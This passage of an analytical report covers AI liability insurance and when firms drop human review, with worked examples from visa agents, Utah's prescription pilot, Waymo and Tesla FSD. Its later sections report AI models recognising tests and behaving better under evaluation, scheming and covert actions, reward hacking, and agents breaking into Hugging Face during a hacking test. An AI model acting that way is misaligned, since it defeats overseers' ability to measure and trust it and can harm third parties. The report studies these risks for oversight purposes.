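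Judging by the table, insurers' growing skill at pricing also matters less than critics suppose. Cutting the loading from 40 per cent to 10 moves the company's threshold only from 1 in 420 to 1 in 330. An agent whose error rate halved every year would make up that difference in about four months. In just under two years it would pass through the whole range of error rates over which the company and society disagree, and society too would then be better off without the clerk. The disagreement lasts much longer if the uninsured harm is large. If that harm were $100,000 a mistake, society would be better off keeping her until the error rate fell to about 1 in 30,000.

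### How many mistakes reviewers catch

The 60 per cent catch rate is an assumption, and measured rates can be lower. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, then asked experts to verify it. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct outputs. If the visa clerk caught 44 per cent, the company would drop her at an error rate of about 1 in 310. If each false alarm also wasted $5 of somebody's time, it would drop her at about 1 in 250.

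Reviewers may also notice a mistake without acting on it. The experts in *EduPanel* revised their own ratings 21 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17 per cent when it was right.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports lower detection rates from real work. In three experiments, the human on the team detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the subordinate agents' errors. A dedicated reviewer might have done better, since the agent in charge also caught many errors and the human had other things to do. The human was most useful for errors that took scientific judgement to recognise, often after looking at a chart.

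Some mistakes are almost impossible to catch by reading. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns AI in legal work, distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling case that the AI never found. A reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the research, because the document doesn't show what is missing. At the visa desk, the agent might file a perfect application for the traveller's destination but omit the transit visa she needs for her stopover. To catch that, the clerk would have to plan the journey herself, which would cost well over $2.

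Catch rates may also fall as agents improve, because people who search for something rare tend to miss more of it when it appears. If the agent's error rate fell to a tenth of its present level and the clerk's catch rate fell from 60 per cent to 30, her work would save a twentieth of what it saves now. Premise 3 would then come true sooner than if only the error rate had fallen, because review would also have become a worse safeguard.

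Software can also give companies a reason to keep human reviewers for longer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people checking whether creditors had met the requirements to win cases that debtors had not contested. It cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than 25 per cent and raised their accuracy by 6 per cent. If a visa clerk spent a quarter less time on each application, she would cost $1.50 an application. Even if she caught no more errors than before, the company would keep her until errors fell to 1 in 560 applications.

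These studies cover very different jobs, and none measures how many errors a clerk catches at an insured firm. Researchers who need a figure often have to assume one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates error-checking in the American food-aid programme SNAP, assumes that staff correct 80 per cent of the errors AI flags, and also tests a lower and a higher rate. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most writing on oversight is either conceptual or relies on artificial checking tasks.

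### What checking costs

The two-dollar review in the visa example is a quick look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) takes a more demanding case from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. An expert needs 404 minutes to do a typical job by hand and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. At $60 an hour, the review costs $109. With the other numbers in the visa example unchanged, review would save money only while the AI got more than 13 per cent of jobs wrong. Firms may therefore abandon review first where the work is hardest to check, unless mistakes there are also much more expensive.

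A reviewer doesn't always have to read everything, though. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI tools on six kinds of document work from financial services to find how much output a person would have to inspect to keep the remaining errors below 1 per cent. The person would have to inspect all of it when a tool gave no sign of how confident it was, 49 per cent when the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, and 44 per cent when it also checked its own work. The 1 per cent target held in 17 of 20 tests without the self-check and 16 of 20 with it, so these reductions came with some additional risk.

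If the visa clerk could read only the riskier half of the applications and still catch 60 per cent of all mistakes, her review would cost an average of $1 per application and be worth its cost until the agent's error rate fell to 1 in 840. That depends on whether the agent can identify the risky applications. On one of Ahuja's tasks, summarising real fund documents, the tools' stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Most of the documents in the other tasks were synthetic and cleaner than real paperwork, so firms may get worse results.

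Systems with similar error rates can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review on 39.2 per cent of tasks and the other on 29.6 per cent.

A firm can also keep its reviewers but give them less time. In Lijo's model, the chance of missing a mistake falls steadily the longer someone looks. He assumes that a mistake takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix once found and 600 minutes to fix if missed. Checking then saves time on average only when the error rate is above about 0.85 per cent. The best checking time is about 12 minutes at an error rate of 10 per cent and about four minutes at 2 per cent.

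In both cases, 0.85 per cent of the finished work contains a mistake. The improvement in the AI saves eight minutes of checking but doesn't reduce the mistakes that customers see. Those fall only once the AI's error rate drops below 0.85 per cent and checking stops altogether. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how people search, and the error rate that customers see changes slightly under other assumptions. But the result shows how a firm facing the right price could gradually relax its supervision without anyone deciding to remove the human.

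### Knowing when to stop

To use the formula, the company needs to know its agent's error rate, and that may depend on who is counting. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes that three AI products had written from medical consultations. The share of notes with a problem ranged from 28 to 97 per cent according to how strict the reviewers' standard was. (Checking 565 notes by machine cost about $530 in fees, or 94 cents each, so an automated check need not be expensive.)

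Once a company settles on a standard, it can estimate the rate of mistakes by auditing. Lijo uses the statistical rule that about 3/*q* audits in a row without a mistake give 95 per cent confidence that mistakes are rarer than *q*. The visa company would need about 1,260 clean applications to justify dropping the clerk on its own account, and about 4,850 to justify it for society as a whole. The clerk's ordinary reading wouldn't be good enough for these audits, because it misses 40 per cent of mistakes. If she were the only auditor, she would have to find nothing wrong in about 2,100 applications to meet even the company's threshold.

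A reviewer that underestimates the error rate can let many errors through. Lijo tested this by having an AI model check figures in short financial briefs. He told it the cost of each lookup and each missed error, set so that a full check was worthwhile when more than 4.5 per cent of briefs contained an error. When he told it the true error rate, it mostly checked everything or nothing, and switched close to that threshold. When he told it the rate was 3 per cent but it was actually 30 per cent, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5 per cent of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. None did when it was told the true rate. The experiment involved only one AI model and provides little evidence about people, but firms are starting to use AI reviewers, and an insurer that relied on an outdated error rate could make the same mistake when setting a premium.

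### Pricing each task by what the agent did

So far every application has carried the same risk. Xu and colleagues propose that insurers price tasks one at a time, so that firms review only the risky ones. The insurance covers an episode, made up of one customer, one task and the trace, a log of everything the agent did. The same command may be harmless on a test database and ruinous on a live one, so an insurer that knows only which AI model the customer uses can't set a sensible price.

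Their system scores each action in the trace. It considers how far damage could spread, how uncertain the agent was, how early in the task the action came and how clearly the log would tie a loss to it. It multiplies all this by a measure of how hard the action is to undo, so reading a file scores zero. A formula turns the combined score into a chance of failure, and the customer's circumstances determine how much a failure would cost. The premium is then

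$$P = (1+\theta)\,\mathbb{E}[L] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{95}(L) + \text{administration}$$

where *θ* is an ordinary loading, *CVaR₉₅* is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases, and *λ* sets how much the insurer charges for those cases.

In their example of the live database migration, the agent takes ten steps. For the first eight, in which the agent mostly reads files, the estimated chance of failure stays below 6 per cent. It jumps to nearly 23 per cent when the agent starts to change the live data. With *θ* at 5 per cent and *λ* at 0.3, the $12,324 premium consists of $6,776 for the expected loss, $5,498 for the bad cases and $50 for administration. The model assumes that an engineer's review costs $80, so calling her in before the ninth step would be worth the money if she prevented a little over 1 per cent of the expected loss.

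The same comparison between the cost of intervening and the claims it would prevent applies to every task. Intervention can mean asking a person, running the action in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) or stopping the agent. A deployment is viable when its value to the buyer covers the expected claims, the charge for bad cases, the cost of any intervention and the administration. In the simulation, when the charge for bad cases was high, 51.5 per cent of tasks were viable without intervention and 67.5 per cent with it. A little human review therefore let more automation go ahead, because it made the remaining risk cheap enough to insure.

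On 1,000 real coding traces, Xu and colleagues compared ways to decide when to intervene.

| Rule | Tasks with an intervention | Average loss in the worst 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Set accurate premiums and never intervene | None | About $11,000 |
| Intervene whenever the agent uses a dangerous type of tool | 25.7 per cent | $5,018 |
| Follow the recommendations of a panel of AI models | 51.3 per cent | About $3,100 |
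| Intervene where it prevents more in claims than it costs | 18.8 per cent | $3,069 |

The $11,000 follows from their finding that the last rule cut these losses by 72 per cent. Accurate premiums did not reduce losses because they only changed who paid. Losses fell when the same information prompted someone to step in. At $80 a review, the targeted rule would cost an average of $15 a task, compared with $41 for the AI panel's recommendations.

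In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks, basing prices on traces cut the average error in estimating a task's expected loss from $17,700 under a flat premium to $569. This result is weaker than it looks, because the simulation generated the traces from the same failure probabilities that the pricing method had to estimate. On 5,000 real coding traces, the trace-based risk score was only modestly better than chance at telling failed tasks from successful ones. Given one of each, it ranked the failed task as riskier about 64 per cent of the time.

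The dollar figures are also scenarios. Xu and colleagues had no settled claims, so they set loss sizes by rules, using public incidents as a rough guide. Experts reviewed 300 of the resulting labels and accepted 295 unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible but can't show that the amounts are right. The review costs, from $20 for low-risk work to $220 for financial operations, come from wage statistics and assumed review times.

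The study also does not show that agents have become reliable enough to work alone. In its coding scenario, 12 per cent of tasks fail and the average claim is $24,300. An $80 review that caught 60 per cent of failures would prevent about $1,750 in losses on an average task, so a firm would rather review every task than none. The savings come from skipping review on the many tasks in which the agent does nothing dangerous.

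The rule works only for agents with a defined job and limited permissions, because an insurer needs a history of similar tasks to learn from. Xu and colleagues don't think a general-purpose agent can be insured this way. They also warn that one faulty model update could cause many claims at once, and pricing each task separately does not prevent this. Even with the charge for bad cases used in the database example, premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8 per cent of simulated periods. An insurer would have to raise that charge or hold other capital. A higher charge would make each prevented claim more valuable, so the insurer would have reason to want more review.

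Like the visa company, the rule leaves out harm that nobody can claim for. It counts only the claims that a review prevents. At the visa desk, it would drop the clerk at 1 in 300, even sooner than the insured company would, because it also leaves out the loading. An insurer could add the traveller's other $4,000 to the calculation, but it has no financial reason to.

### Insured prescriptions in Utah

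Nobody seems to have published a study of firms that removed human review after buying AI insurance. Driving has a longer record of machines replacing human supervision, but the nearest case among AI agents is a pilot program in Utah, where a start-up called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The company has insurance and intends to remove doctors from most decisions, but has not yet done so.

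The pilot began around the start of 2026 and covers 190 common medicines, excluding drugs that people may abuse, such as painkillers. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI would handle that class alone. Fortune (2026) adds that doctors would then check a random 10 per cent.

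A doctor who costs $120 an hour uses up the whole $4 fee by spending two minutes on a renewal, so the company would want to stop reviewing every one. Checking one renewal in ten would bring the average review cost down to 40 cents per renewal.

By Lijo's rule, 250 flawless renewals would show only that mistakes are probably rarer than about 1 in 84. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that doctors will also review the next 1,000 after they are issued. If those were flawless too, the figure would improve to about 1 in 420, but the AI would already have issued those 1,000 on its own.

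In the first five months of Utah's pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory test, for the other 9 per cent. They thought 31 per cent of the cases the AI had passed to them didn't need a doctor. It is hard to say how many of these disagreements were mistakes. According to a State of Utah presentation, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and most of the disagreements were mild. Doctronic's own doctors supplied the data, and the state has since started an independent review.

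Insurance hasn't been enough to remove the doctors, because Doctronic's agreement with the state requires them at this stage, whatever the insurer would accept. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every prescription. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the whole pilot to be suspended. After the five-month results came out in May, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that there were still "doctors in the loop" (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*).

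Insurance couldn't have made the pilot legal either. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, found the contract unclear about what Doctronic would owe if the AI's mistakes injured patients. This affects the break-even point because a firm that expects to owe less for each mistake has less reason to pay a doctor to catch it. Utah has since changed the pilot's terms to clarify liability.

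## Self-driving cars and cheaper cover for the machine

Doctronic still has doctors involved, but Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs thousands of cars with nobody at the wheel. Driving is therefore the best available test of two premises in the argument that insurance licenses autonomy: that cover gets cheaper as errors fall and data accumulate, and that firms stop paying people to supervise the machine once insuring it costs less.

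### Claims against cars without drivers

In December 2024 Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re published a study of liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) compares those claims with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The last column of the table shows a separate calculation of how much chance could have affected the result.

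| Type of claim | Expected from human drivers | Driverless cars | Reduction | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88 per cent | 78 to 95 per cent |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92 per cent | 72 to 99 per cent |

The figures for human drivers come from Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. The researchers adjusted this baseline by zip code to reflect the areas where the robotaxis worked, using a method that Swiss Re and Waymo had introduced in *Comparative safety performance of autonomous and human drivers*. They made a second baseline from cars of model years 2018 to 2021 with aids such as automatic emergency braking. The reductions against those cars were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer vehicles alone don't explain Waymo's advantage.

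Both partners have an interest in the findings. Trent Victor, a co-author, directs safety research at Waymo, and Swiss Re could sell reinsurance for driverless fleets. Swiss Re's head of property and casualty solutions said that insurance data could provide "the framework needed to support widespread adoption", which is close to what critics of insurance fear.

Two injury claims are also very few. If claims arrive independently at a steady rate (a Poisson process), a count of two is compatible with a true average of anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by the 26 expected claims gives 1 to 28 per cent of the human rate, hence the range of 72 to 99 per cent. The calculation treats the human baseline as exact. Chance hardly affects the baseline, which rests on half a million claims, but it could still be wrong if Waymo's cars drove on easier roads or at quieter hours. Both injury claims were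 still open when the study came out, so their final cost was unknown. NBC Bay Area reported that some traffic safety experts had warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few miles. Showing a lower death rate would take far more miles.

A driverless car would be much cheaper to insure even at the pessimistic end of these ranges. If a property claim costs $5,000 on average and an injury claim $50,000, human drivers would cost a liability insurer about 6.7 cents a mile. Driverless cars would cost about 0.6 cents a mile, or 1.8 cents at the worst end of both ranges.

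The study compares the machine with a human driver, not with the same machine under supervision, so it doesn't show how many crashes a supervisor would have prevented. But her wages would exceed any likely saving on insurance. At $30 an hour, in a car that averages 15 miles an hour, she costs $2 a mile. If the car crashed as often as human drivers do, the insurer added a loading of 40 per cent, and she prevented every crash, the premium would fall by about 9 cents a mile. The machine would have to be more than 20 times as dangerous as an ordinary driver before the saving on the premium alone covered her wages.

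So the premise about dropping supervision holds here. Defenders of pricing should worry that, if premiums had been the only constraint, companies could have removed the supervisor long before the car was safe. Companies kept supervisors in their test cars for other reasons, including permits and the fear of one notorious crash. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines* that a single crash was enough to shut down each of the driverless programmes at Uber and Cruise.

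### Newer crash figures and a run of recalls

Nobody seems to have published a larger count of claims since 2024, but there are newer counts of crashes. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, again including Victor, published a peer-reviewed paper comparing 56.7 million Waymo miles with human driving. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025), the paper found that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that, of the paper's eleven crash groups, collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most.

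In a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars, Teoh and his co-authors checked Waymo's safety record from outside the company. Their main difficulty was that Waymo had to report scrapes that ordinary drivers would not, while people fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 incidents involving highly automated vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent. On that basis, driverless Waymos had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024.

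That is a smaller reduction than in the claims study, partly because liability claims mostly leave out crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often.

Waymo's own latest figures cover more than 270 million miles to the end of June 2026. The company reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than its benchmark for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025.

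During the same period Waymo had to recall its software several times.

| Date | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | Recall of more than 3,000 cars |
| May 2026 | Failed to stop fully at flooded roads | Recall of 3,791 cars |
| June 2026 | Entered closed freeway work zones, at least 13 times | Recall of 3,871 cars |
| November 2026 | Drove in closed freeway lanes, and mishandled traffic directed by hand | Two more recalls |

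The May figure comes from Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) and the June figures from Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). The school-bus repair may not have worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the federal safety regulator opened an inquiry in November because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had fixed the fault. Waymo responds that it has had no citations since March. Federal investigators are also looking into a January crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

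Most of these faults would barely affect a premium. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed freeway lanes, so a liability insurer had nothing to pay. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that California's regulator still barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and that the company then stopped using freeways across the United States. Waymo's good claims record was also of limited relevance to freeways, since its driverless cars had stayed off them until the end of 2024.

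### Why more miles don't settle the price

An insurer with little experience of a city normally combines that city's own record with the average for all cities. The weight it puts on the city's record is

$$Z = \frac{w}{w+K}$$

where *w* is the number of miles driven there. *K* is large when a city's results jump about by chance, and small when cities really do differ. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied this to 648 Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles. Phoenix, with 47 million miles, got a weight of 46 per cent. Austin, with 7 million, got 12 per cent. Austin's cars reported 10.2 crashes per million miles against an average of 5.6, yet the formula puts its rate at only 6.1, because most of the weight goes to the average. (These are crashes of every kind, whoever was at fault, and they happen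 more than ten times as often as liability claims.)

The estimates are hardly usable for a city with no driverless miles. Jang's model puts Miami's crash rate between 0.05 and 11.3 per million miles. Its middle estimate, 0.68, also looks too low, since every city with a real record had a rate of at least 2.9.

An insurer also learns slowly about cars that rarely crash. At the human rate in the Swiss Re study, 100 claims take about 24 million miles to accumulate, compared with about 230 million at Waymo's rate. By then Waymo will have changed its software, and Jang treats each release as a potentially different risk, whereas the population of human drivers changes only gradually. The premise about falling prices assumes that errors fall while data grow, but here useful data grow more slowly because errors fall. An insurer can be confident that Waymo's cars deserve a much lower premium than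 human drivers without knowing whether the newest release is twice as dangerous as the last.

### Half price while the car steers

In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade began pricing human and machine driving separately in the same car. Customers pay a base rate plus a per-mile charge, which falls by about half while Tesla's Full Self-Driving is on. Claims Journal's *Lemonade Launching Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (2026) adds that the price can depend on the software version and the precision of the car's sensors. Lemonade gets the data from the car through a connection Tesla provides.

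Suppose a driver covers 12,000 miles a year and pays a base rate of $600 plus 6 cents a mile, with 3 cents off each mile the self-driving system drives. She pays $1,320 a year if she never uses the system, $1,140 if she uses it for half her miles, and $960 if she uses it for all of them.

Tesla's own insurance arm offers a smaller discount, which is odd given that Tesla has the most data and makes the boldest claims about its software. Electrek's *Lemonade launches Tesla FSD insurance with 50% discount* reports a maximum of 10 per cent off certain parts of the policy, which a customer reaches by using the system for half her miles. If those parts made up $900 of the same $1,320, she would save at most $90, and using the system for more than half her miles would not increase the saving.

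Despite its name, Full Self-Driving requires a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary, and the driver remains legally responsible for the car. Lemonade's president, Shai Wininger, told Reuters that the 50 per cent discount reflects how much better "you as a driver" become with the system, not how well it drives alone. The discount is therefore for supervised driving, but it applies to every mile with the system on, however closely the driver is watching. Lemonade's separate discounts for safe driving may help, but if drivers come to trust the car and look at their phones, the safety estimate behind the 50 per cent will no longer apply to them.

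Lemonade explains the discount by citing Tesla's own report of 52 per cent fewer crashes with the system on. The same report gives reductions of 14 per cent on highways and 63 per cent elsewhere. The highway figure would justify cutting a 6-cent per-mile rate to 5.2 cents, not to 3. The comparison may also overstate the system's safety if people switch it on for easy stretches and drive the difficult ones themselves. Electrek notes that nobody has peer-reviewed Tesla's data. According to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Drivers Get 50% Insurance Cut*, the federal regulator is investigating about 2.88 million Teslas after reports that cars using the system ran red lights and broke other traffic laws.

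Lemonade loses money if it has set the price too low, so its discount is better evidence than an advertisement. But it might accept some losses for a while to win customers. Claims data for these miles would show whether the price covers the risk, but Lemonade seems not to have published any. It extended the offer to Colorado in June (Recamara, *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*, 2026) and in October to Teslas with older hardware, which it had previously excluded (Lemonade, 2026). At the launch, it promised to lower prices as the software got safer, but in late October the discount was still about 50 per cent, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026).

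### What other AI agents lack

Cars are unusually well suited to insurance. Small crashes are common, people have been making claims for them for generations, and insurers can charge by the mile. Most places also require drivers to have liability cover, so insurers cover careful and careless drivers alike. By PYMNTS's count, 38 American states have rules on liability cover for self-driving vehicles. California's minimum is the highest, at $5 million, and Arkansas's is the lowest, at $750,000. Unlike the travel company, a robotaxi company in those states can't save the loading by going uninsured.

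Britain has gone further and settled who pays first. Normally a person hurt in a crash must show that a driver was careless, which is hard when there was no driver and the evidence is in the manufacturer's software. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who may be the person in the driver's seat. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer can pay less if the victim was partly to blame, and can refuse to pay a policyholder who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update. The Act covers only vehicles that the government recognises as able to drive themselves, so it doesn't help someone hit by a Tesla that a person was supposed to supervise.

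Because the insurer pays even when nobody was careless, premiums should reflect more of the harm that each extra mile causes than they would under a negligence rule. The insurer's right to recover from the manufacturer may matter less when it also insures the manufacturer. PYMNTS reports that Allianz Partners will sell Waymo both fleet and product liability insurance for its London launch, so the same insurer could end up paying a claim against Waymo as the maker.

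Other AI agents have few of these advantages.

| What helps an insurer | Cars | Office agents | Coding agents | Financial agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent small claims | Yes | Frequent errors, fewer claims | Frequent bugs, few claims | Probably, from mistaken payments |
| Long record of human errors | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Partly, at banks |
| Simple unit of use | Miles | Requests, if they are alike | None that tracks the risk well | Payments, if weighted by size |
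| Compulsory cover | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | In some regulated professions |

The refund desk is most like a self-driving car, because it handles thousands of similar requests and its errors cost about the same each time. Coding agents are least like one, because insurers have no body of settled claims for them and no good measure of how often human programmers delete a customer's database.

Insurance pricing favours self-driving cars, and fewer people probably get hurt per mile as a result. Swiss Re knew how many claims to expect from human drivers, so it could test whether the driver that was cheaper to insure was also safer. An insurer of coding agents has no such claims data for comparison.

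## Rare and concealed failures that claims records miss

Waymo's claims record is good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, which are about 70 times rarer than reported injuries on American roads, and weaker still about faults introduced by a recent software update. Insurers of other AI agents have the same problem and far less data. A clean record can mislead them because the failure is rare, the system has since changed, or it behaves well only when observed.

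In the argument that insurance licenses autonomy, premiums fall as insurers gather more data. A lower premium is a good reason to let an agent work alone only if the data include the failures that would do the most harm.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a bank has an agent that makes large transfers for business customers. It has completed 10,000 transfers without a failure, and the worst failure would cost $100 million. If the chance of that failure is *p* on each transfer, the chance of getting through *n* transfers without one is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. A statistician can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any *p* so high that a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest value left is the one for which

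$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three, which also lay behind the visa company's audits.

The bank's true failure rate could therefore be between zero and 3 in 10,000, and its expected loss between zero and $30,000 a transfer. Showing that the expected loss is below $1 a transfer would require 300 million clean transfers, which would take 30,000 years at 10,000 a year. A $10 million policy limit would cut the upper end of the insurer's expected loss to $3,000 a transfer, but it would leave the bank and its customers to cover the other $90 million of the loss from a failure.

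Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. Human drivers in America had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars were no worse on that measure.

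Real cars will sometimes kill people, so the company will need far more miles. To estimate a death rate to within 20 per cent, it would need to record 96 deaths. At human drivers' fatality rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock point out that safety becomes harder to measure as the cars improve.

The pessimism about driving 275 million miles now looks dated, because Waymo has thousands of cars and has driven about that far. But the calculation assumes that there are no deaths and that the car stays the same throughout, and Waymo has changed its software many times.

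### Blending one client's record with the rest

An insurer would blend the bank's own failure rate with the average for similar clients, using credibility weighting, the method that Jang applied to Waymo's cities. The bank's own record gets a weight of *n/(n + K)*, where *n* is now the number of transfers instead of miles. If clients' true failure rates differ from one another by about as much as the average itself, *K* is roughly one divided by the average rate. *K* is then about 10,000 for a failure that happens once in 10,000 transfers and about a million for one that happens once in a million, so the same clean record gets much less weight for the rarer failure.

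| Failure | Class average | Expected loss at that rate | Weight on 10,000 clean transfers | Expected loss after blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 sent to the wrong account | 1 in 10,000 | $0.50 | 50 per cent | $0.25 |
| $100 million loss | 1 in 1 million | $100 | 1 per cent | $99 |

The bank's good record halves the price of small mistakes and takes 1 per cent off the price of a disaster. This is statistically sensible but does little to encourage care. Suppose the bank hires someone to approve each transfer, at a cost of $20 per transfer, and she halves the chance of the $100 million loss. She prevents $50 of expected harm each time. After another 10,000 clean transfers, an insurer that looked only at claims would lower its estimate from $99 to $98. It would do the same if the bank had never hired her or had since let her go.

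The insurer may not know the class average either. If 100 banks have each made 10,000 transfers without a disaster, by the rule of three the disaster rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, an expected loss of $300 a transfer. One insurer might guess $100 and another $1. Claims won't show for a long time whether either is wrong, and the insurer with the lower guess will probably get the business.

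### Records that go out of date

All this assumes that the agent making the next transfer is the same as the one that made the last 10,000. Trout and colleagues think data about AI agents lose their value in months. They estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. They also estimate that developing a system, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months for agents, compared with ten years for cars and 50 for nuclear plants.

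An insurer could give old data less weight. Suppose the bank's agent is updated every three months, makes 2,500 transfers between updates, and the insurer halves the weight of earlier transfers at each update. The record would never count for more than 5,000 transfers, so the upper limit on the failure rate would never fall below about 6 in 10,000, or $60,000 a transfer, however long the agent went without a disaster.

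An update may equally make the agent safer. An insurer that relies on the old record will then charge too much, and the more careful clients may go without cover.

An agent's job can change even if its software doesn't. If the bank capped transfers at $1 million while the agent built up its record and then raised the cap to $100 million, the agent built that record without any chance to make the largest mistake it could make now. Trout and colleagues report that, in the experience of one insurer's partners, a company's use of AI often changes sharply when it moves from a pilot to ordinary operations. An insurer that last asked about the agent during the pilot would be basing its price on a different activity from the one it now covers.

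Claims also arrive late, and some are never made. A failing agent may keep producing plausible but wrong work instead of crashing, so nobody knows there is anything to claim for. Many lawsuits settle in private, and others take years. By the time an insurer learns what a failure cost, the bank may have replaced the agent several times.

### Systems that can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave AI models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

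Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the system behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that it can. They trained OpenAI models to stop taking covert actions, such as hiding what they had done from the user, and one model's rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that models behaved better when they were more aware of this and worse when they were less aware. They couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising tests. An insurer that took the two figures at face value would have cut its estimate of covert behaviour more than thirtyfold.

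Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, and neither measured insured losses. But they show that a model's good behaviour in a test does not always represent how it behaves in actual use.

AI systems can also cheat to get a better score. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that one OpenAI model cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks and in under 1 per cent at another. Cheating was more common where the model could see how the scoring worked. An insurer that used scores gained this way to judge reliability would overestimate how well the agent did its job.

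The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also taking a test. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. On either account, the agents did the damage during the test while trying to do well in it, so this was not a case of a system behaving well for its examiners and badly in private.

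### What an insurer would have seen before the Hugging Face attack

If an insurer had been deciding on 1 July 2026 whether to renew OpenAI's liability cover, the claims history would probably have looked clean, because no claim over a rogue agent attacking another company was on public record.

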